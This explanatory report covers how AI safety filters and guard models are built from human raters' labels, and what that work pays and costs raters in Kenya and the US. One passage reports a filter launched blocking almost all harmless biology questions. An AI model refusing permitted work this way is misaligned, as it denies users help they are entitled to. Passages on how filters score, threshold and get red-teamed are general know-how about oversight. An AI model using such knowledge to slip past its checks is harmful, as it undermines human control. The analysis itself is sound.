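# Human raters and AI safety filters: how the filters are made, what the work does to raters, and how bias is tested

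## What is an output filter, and what do human raters do for it?

An output filter is a program that checks what a generative AI model produces, and often what users ask of it, and blocks or flags whatever breaks a policy. The policy usually contains a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories, such as hate speech, harassment or sexual content, with a definition of each. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators use these filters because their models were trained on huge collections of web text and images and can reproduce the harmful material in them. Many filters are also trained by machine learning, using examples of harmful and harmless material, many of them labelled by people. These people are called raters, and they are paid to label, score or compare text or images for AI training. Companies and researchers also call them annotators, labellers or data workers.

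### Three places where a system can stop harmful text

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who build on Google's Gemini models, includes a sample request that shows how the parts of such a system work. In it, the developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark.

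The earliest safeguard is the pretraining filter, a word list or classifier that removes text or images from the data before the developer trains a model on them. Some filters are crude. One of the four that Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) removes any text containing a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, whatever the context. For the open multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), the developers instead trained a toxicity classifier for each language and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores. This quota removes the same share from every language, even if one language's web pages are much more toxic than another's. The public description is less detailed for a current commercial model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "safety filtering before training" and, for illegal material,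 possible use of keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

A filter may check a request first and block it before it reaches the generative model. If the request passes, the model may still decline it because of its training. This is called a refusal, and it involves no separate filter. Developers measure refusals separately from filters. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on the model with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and also measured how often the model refused legitimate requests.

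In Google's example, the model wrote a response instead of refusing, and the response was not mild enough to pass the output filter. The filter scored it as probable harassment and removed its text, so the developer's program had nothing to display. Google notes that the filter sends no feedback to the model, so the model does not learn from the block.

A user often cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. When a filter blocks a prompt, the system may automatically return a refusal message much like the model's own, as in the set-up that *GSPR* (2025) describes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead passes blocked biology questions from its Fable 5 model to a less capable one. In the guide to its moderation service, OpenAI tells developers that the model generates its answer as usual and that they must decide what to do with the scores that come with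 it. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can itself be flagged, because it may discuss the harmful thing. Testing a chatbot only through its chat window therefore measures the combined effect of the model and its filters.

Filters appeal to developers partly because they are quick to change. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that cleaning the training data or altering the model can require new data or retraining, while a developer can add or adjust a filter around a finished model. A classifier used as a filter can also help clean training data, as OpenAI's moderation service did for its GPT-5 models.

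### From text to score, and from score to block

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. In the *Apertus* filter, a language model first converts a document into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. A small neural network then combines those numbers into a toxicity score. Training adjusts the network's weights until documents that people labelled toxic tend to score high and the others low. The score therefore predicts how people would label the document. If raters consistently mislabelled some kind of sentence, a classifier that predicted their labels perfectly would repeat the mistake.

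Newer filters are often guard models, which are themselves language models. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses labelled for safety, according to *TRACE* (2026). A guard model typically takes in the text and the taxonomy and returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", with the category of harm. The verdict is still based on a probability that the model assigns to "unsafe". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates the model's work into two tasks: deciding whether the user's request is unsafe, and deciding whether the response is unsafe given that request. The second task requires both the request and the response. For example, "Yes, that dose would be enough" is harmless after a question about a headache but dangerous after a question about poisoning someone.

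A filter blocks a text *x* when its score, *s*(*x*), is above a threshold, *t*. Google's filter is a little coarser. It gives each response a probability score between 0 and 1 for each of four harm categories, sorts the score into one of four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and blocks responses at or above the level the developer has chosen. A second score estimates how severe the harm would be, because a response that is unlikely to be harmful could still cause severe harm. The list of insults to the universe scored 0.72 for harassment, which is medium, and the sample code blocked everything rated low or higher. The filter would have allowed the list if the developer had chosen to block only the high level.

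Developers do not have to use these settings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, though fixed filters against child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on. Two products built on the same model can therefore block quite different content.

The stubbed toe is an example of over-blocking, which means flagging harmless content. Google's definition of harassment requires abuse aimed at "another individual", and these insults were aimed at the universe. In another sample in the same guide, the same request scored 0.0003 for harassment and passed. Google does not print either list of insults, and the two samples name different Gemini versions, so it is unclear whether the second list was milder or the filter had changed. Under-blocking is the opposite error, which means passing harmful content. For example, a filter that only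 checks for words on a list of slurs would pass the sentence "Nobody should rent a flat to people from that country" because it contains no slur.

Researchers measure over-blocking by the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and under-blocking by the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. For example, if 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 40 harmful messages and misses 10. It also flags 38 of the 950 harmless messages, so despite the low false positive rate, nearly half of the 78 messages it flags are harmless.

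Lowering the threshold lets less harmful text through but blocks more innocent text. Reducing both errors at once takes a better classifier, which usually means better labels or clearer rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many were harmless, because it feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, and the company reports that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product and gives no false negative rate.

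### What raters do

Labelling is the work closest to the filter. A rater reads a passage or looks at an image, compares it with the taxonomy and records which categories apply, if any. The passages may come from the web, users' conversations or an AI model. Rachael Sawyer worked on Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. She began by checking the model's summaries of meeting notes and chats, and at times had to flag violent and sexually explicit text it had generated, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian in September 2025 (*How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*).

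Raters also rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to adjust the generative model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This work mainly shapes refusals. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making explosives, training makes the model more likely to refuse.

A third task is to write hostile test prompts, which are requests designed to draw harmful material out of a model or to slip past its filter. Hao and colleagues at Google gathered 10,226 prompts to test an image generator, and about half were hostile. They generated 6,887 of the prompts from templates and took 1,265 from what they call "adversarial testing rooms". These researchers collected the prompts themselves, but paid data workers increasingly test chatbots for harmful content, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for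 AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026). AI models now write hostile prompts too. OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed set on which it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Finally, raters check other raters. A second person may label the same item independently, or a more senior one may review a sample. Disagreement is common even in small, attentive teams. In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students each decided whether to remove 500 web sentences from a training set. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), and theirs was 0.46. The sample deliberately favored sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so kappa would probably have been higher for routine material.

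Some of this work needs specialists. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes the large workforce that labels general material from the smaller group of doctors, lawyers and other experts who label material in their own fields. The general workforce has handled most of the violent and sexual content.

### From the developer to the worker

AI developers rarely employ raters directly. A developer typically sets the task and the deadline and pays another company to recruit the raters. Silva, writing for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, searched public sources and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such companies, 18 of them for Amazon alone. The true number is probably higher, since developers seldom disclose their suppliers.

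The intermediaries are either outsourcing firms or crowdwork platforms. Outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, employ or contract workers and deliver a service to the client. Crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, post tasks to a large pool of remote independent contractors, who earn money for each task only if the client accepts the result. Of the 30 companies, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. Some of it is also done in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers there, who also work for technology companies through layers of contractors.

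One developer may use many of these chains at once. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Workers at the far end of a chain may not know whom they are working for. Privacy International cites Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, and whose projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Because of this secrecy, researchers can seldom link a particular filter to the people who labelled its training data, so most evidence about raters' conditions describes data work in general.

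Much of the evidence on psychological injury comes from content moderators, who review what users post on platforms such as Facebook or TikTok and decide whether it stays up. A rater's decision goes into a dataset and takes effect later, through whatever system learns from it. Both jobs can involve viewing the same murders and abuse, and sometimes working for the same employers. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) discusses them together for that reason, and when workers in Nairobi wrote to President Biden in May 2024, labellers who had worked on ChatGPT signed alongside moderators. However, a moderator may spend every shift on posts that other people have reported, many of them videos of real events, while a rater may alternate between disturbing text and meeting notes. Findings about moderators are a reasonable guide to what raters risk,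 but they do not show how many raters come to harm.

### Two meanings of "bias"

A company that announces a filter against bias may mean that the filter catches prejudiced output, such as slurs, demeaning stereotypes and calls to exclude a group. Researchers who report that a filter is biased usually mean that it treats groups unequally. For example, it may block harmless sentences about Muslims more often than harmless sentences about Christians, or miss insults to one group that it would catch if they named another. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers both meanings. It lists hate based on race, religion, nationality and other attributes among the things the company's moderation classifier detects, and warns that the classifier may itself be biased with respect to demographic attributes.

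A filter meant to block insults can also block harmless text. One sentence in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues praises a story's two most compelling characters, a young lesbian and an African-American drag queen, and uses a word for the lesbian that can be either an insult or a term of pride. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but the human annotators would have kept it. A filter that blocked every sentence naming a minority would stop every insult that named it, but would also block harmless sentences that named it, including those written by its own members.

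## How are raters' judgements turned into a filter?

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how labels become a filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier behind the moderation service the company offered developers in 2022. Part of the method is out of date because language models now do much of the labelling. Other parts are still in use, and several newer filters were trained or tested on OpenAI's labels.

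### Writing the rules

The researchers began with five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They split the first three by severity. For hateful content, the more serious level covers threats and calls for violence against a group, and the less serious level covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. Raters also had two labels for text that mentions a group but should pass, one for neutral statements about identity and one for hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. The classifier produces eight scores, one for each broad category and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

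Finer categories make a rater's task easier. Someone who can only choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" has to decide how to label a news report that quotes a racist speech, and the next rater may decide differently. With a separate label for quoted hate, raters don't have to make that choice. Markov and colleagues found that subcategories could greatly reduce disagreement, but difficult cases remained, so OpenAI also held regular calibration sessions on borderline texts and texts on which the outside raters and the company's auditors had disagreed. Afterwards, OpenAI rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

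Calibration makes labels more consistent by bringing raters closer to OpenAI's interpretation of the policy. It cannot show that this interpretation is right, and the researchers acknowledge that they fitted the taxonomy to data from a largely American context.

Markov and colleagues do not name the companies that supplied the raters, referring only to "our data vendors". Their acknowledgements thank "data workers" without naming them. They say that counsellors vetted the raters beforehand and that raters could opt out at any point.

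### Choosing what raters read

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, so it is hard to find. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, a team picking prompts at random would have to read nearly 600,000 to collect 100 examples.

In some categories OpenAI had almost no examples to start from, so it used its language model GPT-3 to write the first ones. Researchers used one template to generate forum posts about self-harm, and could vary the narrator, the timing and the standard of writing. OpenAI needed these examples to train the raters as well as the classifier, so some of the first self-harm posts they read were probably machine-written.

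Once OpenAI had a first classifier, it used active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the texts people label next. Each round began with a large random sample of text from the company's own services, with personal information masked. The classifier scored every text, and three methods then selected from this pool in parallel. The first picked at random, which kept the training data close to what people really write. The second picked from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, because these were likely violations. The third picked texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would improve it most.

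OpenAI pooled the three selections and weighted each kind of text by the square root of its size, which reduced the dominance of the most common kinds. A kind a hundred times as common as another got only ten times the weight. Raters labelled the result, and OpenAI retrained the classifier before starting the next round.

To test active learning, the researchers ran three rounds with it and three with random sampling. Both runs started from the same 6,000 public examples. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 texts, and about 2,000 of them went to raters. After three rounds, active learning had improved detection more than random sampling in every category. About 40% of the texts it chose for raters broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the randomly chosen texts.

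In a batch of 1,000 texts, raters would therefore see about 34 undesired texts under random sampling and about 405 under active learning. Texts with sexual content would rise from 15 to 255, those with extremely graphic violence from 2 or 3 to 43, and those with sexual content involving minors from 2 to 24. These counts are inferred from the paper's percentages. Markov and colleagues do not report how many texts a rater read in a shift or how the vendors divided the batches, and OpenAI adjusted the mix of the three methods over time.

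The effect of active learning on raters also depends on whether the developer wants a fixed number of labels or a fixed number of harmful examples. If it pays for a fixed number of labels, raters read about twelve times as many harmful texts as they would with random sampling. If it needs a fixed number of harmful examples, raters read the same number of harmful texts either way, but far fewer harmless ones. Finding 405 harmful texts takes 1,000 texts with active learning and about 11,800 with random sampling, so raters read about 10,800 fewer harmless texts and the harmful ones come much closer together.

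### Checking the labels

OpenAI's auditors relabelled samples of the raters' work. Random samples would have been of little use, because only 0.17% of random texts were hateful, and a rater who never flagged hate would still agree with the auditor on 99.8% of them. For each of the eight categories, the auditors instead took 10 texts that raters had labelled undesired and 10 texts to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The auditors could find wrongful flags in the first group, and the second helped them find harmful texts that the raters had missed.

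The auditors summed up each category in an F1 score, a measure that most research on filters uses. It combines precision, which here is the share of the raters' flags that the auditor confirmed, with recall, the share of the auditor's flags that the raters had also made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the raters flagged 12 of the 20 texts and the auditor flagged 14, with 10 in common. Precision is 10/12, recall is 10/14, and F1 is 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. OpenAI used low scores in individual categories to identify where the raters needed retraining.

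OpenAI also used classifiers to look for mislabelled texts. Because a model tends to repeat errors in the labels it was trained on, OpenAI from time to time split the training data into two parts, trained a separate model on each, and used each model to score the other part. It flagged a text when the model's prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of these were mislabelled, raters labelled all the flagged texts again.

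This method finds isolated mistakes well, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that most raters make, because both models will have learned it.

### Training on the labels

The classifier was a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each score, and trained the model on the labelled texts. An experiment with three mixtures of training data shows how much the raters' labels on users' texts contributed. The smallest mixture held about 90,000 public examples, including web text that OpenAI's raters had labelled. The next added 69,000 synthetic sentences, which the researchers had designed partly to reduce bias against identity groups. The largest added 60,000 labelled texts from users.

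The researchers tested all three on real traffic, using a score that summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. For hateful content, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.55 with the synthetic sentences and to 0.84 with the users' texts. For self-harm, it rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.62. Some of the gain may come from having more data, but in another test performance fell when the researchers added a large volume of GPT-3's writing. They had labelled it automatically, according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write or the examples they had shown it, and they suspected that many of the labels were wrong.

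A classifier can learn the wrong rule even from accurate labels. One version of OpenAI's model scored the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were undesired, so the model had probably learned to associate the words themselves with hate. To look for such cases, the researchers deleted words from flagged texts until the score dropped below 0.8, which left only the words responsible for the high score. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. The researchers estimated that about 97% of the remaining words were unsafe, and they examined the rest by hand.

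### From human labels to model-written labels

Meta's first guard model, Llama Guard, still learned from people's labels, but from far fewer of them. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took prompts from conversations Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research and had a Llama model write the responses. They gave the 13,997 pairs to Meta's in-house red team, specialists in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. For each pair, the team recorded whether the prompt and the response were safe and which category each belonged to. About 48% of the prompts and 53% of the responses were unsafe, so harmful text made up an even larger share of what this team read than of the text active learning had selected for OpenAI's raters.

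Inan and colleagues got extra use out of each label by editing the instructions that came with it. If an example broke the rule on weapons, they could delete that rule from the instructions and change the correct answer to "safe". This trains the guard model to apply only the rules in its instructions, so a developer can later give it a different set of rules.

According to Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), its researchers assembled about 134,000 texts, 120,000 of them written by a model and the rest taken from Anthropic's conversations. They then used active learning to cut these to 15,000. Their method favours texts whose estimated probability of breaking a rule is close to one half. It also groups similar texts into clusters and takes from each cluster in turn, to avoid filling the batch with near-duplicates. Three raters labelled every text, and the majority decided the label.

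ShieldGemma learned from these labels to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a given rule. With Google's standard settings, the model's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Because the texts were synthetic, Google's raters did not have to read users' private conversations, but they still had to read harmful material. Of the 4,500 texts that Google set aside for testing, 1,829 (41%) broke at least one rule, almost the same share as in OpenAI's actively chosen batches. Three raters read each of the 15,000 texts, for a total of 45,000 readings.

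Models did most of the labelling for WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used GPT-4 to label or check most of the 86,759 training items, and OpenAI's moderation service to label prompts from real chatbot conversations. People audited a sample of 500 items. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4's on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful and 95% for whether the response was a refusal, but only 82% for whether the response was harmful. GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong where they differed, because human raters also agreed only moderately with one another about harmful responses. For the test set, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt–response pairs. Rao and colleagues paid the raters $4,305 in total, including for the audit.

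Alibaba built Qwen3Guard the same way on a much larger scale, with 1.19 million training examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) mentions some human-labelled examples but gives no number. Several Qwen models each proposed a label for the unlabelled texts, and the team combined their votes, using a small human-labelled set as a guide. The resulting safety labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 against a separate human-labelled set. People also spot-checked machine translations into 15 languages and labelled some of the test material.

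The Qwen Team borrowed OpenAI's idea of splitting the data, but used models in place of the auditors and raters. On each half, it trained one model that tended to label texts "unsafe" and another that tended to label them "safe", then ran both on the other half. Texts that the two models labelled differently got a new label, "controversial", which a developer can treat as either safe or unsafe. The team then split the data again and used a larger Qwen model to help correct labels that looked wrong.

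Anthropic's method needs no separate labelling step for most of its data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a written list of rules, called a constitution, that defines allowed and disallowed kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude helps to generate prompts and responses of each kind, so the developer's request determines the label. A contractor supplied harmless queries to reduce over-blocking. Much of the recorded human effort went into testing, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat a prototype.

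In 2022, labelling text by what a model was asked to write made OpenAI's classifier worse. Anthropic had a much stronger model to write the text and a narrower target, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its automated tests, an improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. But the attacks were synthetic, and the tests do not show that the method would work as well for hate speech, where what is allowed depends more on context and on who is speaking.

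Other filters now start from a constitution too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model for user prompts, criticises ordinary taxonomies because a category such as violence contains both harmful and legitimate requests. Its developers wrote down both sides of each boundary, including permitted uses such as journalism and support for victims, before generating any synthetic examples. Anthropic has changed the architecture of its own system. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), a probe that uses little compute reads Claude's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, but Anthropic does not report who or what labelled the probe's training data.

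OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reduces the need for labels in another way. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes its two models as adaptations of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, without being shown the policy itself. When the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read a policy that the developer supplies and reason about whether a text breaks it, so the developer can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph, with no new labels. The trade publication TechInformed noted OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on large sets of labels can still do better on some complex risks, and that the reasoning models may be too slow or costly to run on everything.

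| Filter | Training material | Source of the labels | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation (2022) | 60,000 user texts, plus public and synthetic text | Mainly outside raters | Wrote rules, labelled, audited, attacked the classifier |
| Llama Guard (2023) | About 10,500 of 13,997 labelled pairs | Meta's in-house red team | Labelled every pair |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | 10,500 texts, mostly synthetic, plus copies with changed identity terms | Three raters per text; copies kept the original label | Labelled every text, checked the copies |
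| WildGuard (2024) | 86,759 items | Mostly GPT-4; also OpenAI's moderation service | Audited 500 items, labelled the test set |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | More than 1.19 million items | Mostly Qwen models, by vote | Labelled reference and test sets, spot-checked translations |
| Constitutional classifiers (2025) | Synthetic text, plus a contractor's harmless queries | Written rules | Supplied harmless queries, attacked the prototype |
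| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | No new examples needed for a new policy | The model, applying the developer's policy | Write the policy for each use |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (2026) | Synthetic examples | Written rules | Set the rules before generating data |

Model-written labels often depend on earlier human work. The moderation service that labelled some of WildGuard's prompts had been trained on raters' judgements. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all reused prompts from Anthropic's datasets. Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without the 9,491 prompts that people had written for earlier projects. These made up only 11% of the training items, and GPT-4 had labelled them. Without them, the average F1 score on public tests of harmful responses fell from 82 to 76 out of 100, a larger drop than when the researchers removed any other source of data.

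Developers also still use human labels to test finished filters. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were all tested on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had published with labels based on its own taxonomy. A filter can do badly on such a test simply because it follows a different policy. The Qwen Team reports that when its largest Qwen3Guard model treats controversial prompts as unsafe, its F1 score is 69 on OpenAI's texts and 91 on Aegis, a stricter human-labelled set. When the model treats them as safe, the scores are 81 and 76. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so much of the difference comes from the rules each group of raters followed.

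## Who are the raters, and what are they paid?

Pay for safety labelling is best documented for the raters who worked on a filter that OpenAI built into ChatGPT, because a TIME journalist saw their payslips. Later surveys cover more people and countries, but most mix safety labelling with other data work, such as rating search results or drawing boxes around cars in photographs.

### OpenAI's raters in Kenya

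In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes the project using internal documents and interviews with four workers. About three dozen people in Kenya worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that they helped build a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and helped remove toxic text from training data. The tool may be the moderation classifier that OpenAI offered developers in 2022, but the company's paper on that classifier does not name its vendors.

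OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour of work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Speed and accuracy earned them commission. After tax, they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The senior labellers who checked their work could take home up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compared these figures with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour. The comparison is rough because minimum wages normally apply before tax.

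Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. Without a breakdown of those costs, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference Sama kept.

The two sides also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. That allows two to four minutes per passage. Sama said the number was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes. Some decisions were hard at either pace. One rater asked OpenAI whether to label a story as sexual violence if a rape victim in it later begins to reciprocate, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no answer.

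All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. They were entitled to counselling, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said this was incorrect and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Four anonymous accounts cannot show how common these experiences were among three dozen people. The evidence on pay is stronger because Perrigo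 could check it against payslips.

The project ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. In February, Sama had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, including some listed in a billing document as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted the child sexual abuse images and had not opened them.

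Four employees, however, said they were told that Sama was ending the work because of a TIME investigation, published on 14 February, into the pay and conditions of its Facebook moderators. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Most of the raters moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had been more than a quarter of their fixed pay, and the rest lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the raters replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

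### Where the work goes, and who does it

Raters work in many countries besides Kenya. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), from the research project Fairwork, lists 116 outsourcing firms that supply data labelling, content moderation or both. Just over half are headquartered in richer countries, but 94% do at least some of the work in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and 80% do all of it there. Of the firms that list their locations, 46% hire in India, 19% in the Philippines and 14% in Colombia. These percentages count companies, so a firm with 50 raters counts as much as one with 5,000. The list also leaves out crowdwork platforms, and many of the firms sell other services too.

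*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 firms that together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Members of the African Content Moderators Union, who helped with the research, said that firms sometimes describe their work only as call-centre services. A contract may call someone a customer service representative when the job also includes labelling and moderation.

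Many data workers are well educated. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe, many of them highly educated. Some were migrants or cared for relatives, which made other jobs harder to get. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News.

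### What general data work pays

Pidoux and colleagues also asked African workers about their pay. The union circulated an online questionnaire through its network, and 81 people answered, nearly all of them in Kenya. Only 21 had labelled data, and 18 of those had also moderated content, so the results mainly concern moderators. Of the 56 who gave their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya were $590. (The paper's total of 42 appears to omit the five who earned less than $100.) Pay below the average may still be above a legal minimum. Most respondents were unemployed when they answered, so some of the pay they reported may be several years old. The researchers present the survey as exploratory and do not claim it is representative.

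Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms on a ten-point scale. It used public documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries, most of whom it recruited through the platforms. Among the platforms that supply data work, Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. None of these five earned the point for ensuring that most workers make at least the local minimum wage, which only four of the 16 platforms earned.

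A low score does not prove underpayment, because Fairwork awards a point only when it finds evidence that a platform meets the standard. To earn the minimum-wage point, a platform must first show that it pays workers for all completed work. Appen told Silva that it has since introduced rates that guarantee the local minimum wage. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, called the ratings "overly subjective" and said its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum. But AFP reported that Remotasks pays around one US cent for some tasks that can take hours. The minimum wage is also a modest standard. According to Silva, none of the four Big Tech suppliers that Fairwork has assessed pays a living wage, meaning enough to cover a worker's basic needs.

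Scores can rise when a company cooperates. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian firm that offers labelling work to refugees, made 14 changes during its assessment, and Alyanak and colleagues gave it 6 out of 10.

Location affects pay even when the work is similar. Silva cites Fairwork's finding that workers in the Global South face worse conditions than workers in richer countries doing the same tasks for the same client, even when their work is as good or better. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that recordings of European Spanish can pay more than three times as much as recordings of Latin American Spanish.

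Raters in the United States earn much more per hour, but many struggle too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the outsourcing firm Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri, where the minimum wage was $13.75 and due to rise to $15. Gill expected to lose the job when the minimum rose.

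The survey does not report pay for safety labelling separately. However, 70% of respondents said an employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, so many had probably seen harmful material or expected to.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Better information exists for one large group of American raters, who work on Gemini and other Google products for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 of them in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Pay started at $16 an hour for "generalist raters" and $20 for "super raters", who do the same kind of work but usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Workers hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds as much as their colleagues, because the agencies took a share of the pay.

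The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* includes results from a pay survey the raters ran themselves. Generalists earned an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85. Among promoted respondents, 70% got no raise with the promotion, and 82.5% of all respondents had no paid leave. The letter doesn't give the number of respondents, so the averages may not hold for the whole workforce.

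Much of this work is grading and rewriting chatbot answers, but some of it is safety labelling. After Rachael Sawyer moved from meeting notes to violent and sexual text, she helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. She declined to sign a waiver acknowledging the risk to her mental health, and GlobalLogic appears not to have pursued the matter. Fraizer does not report the pay for her project separately.

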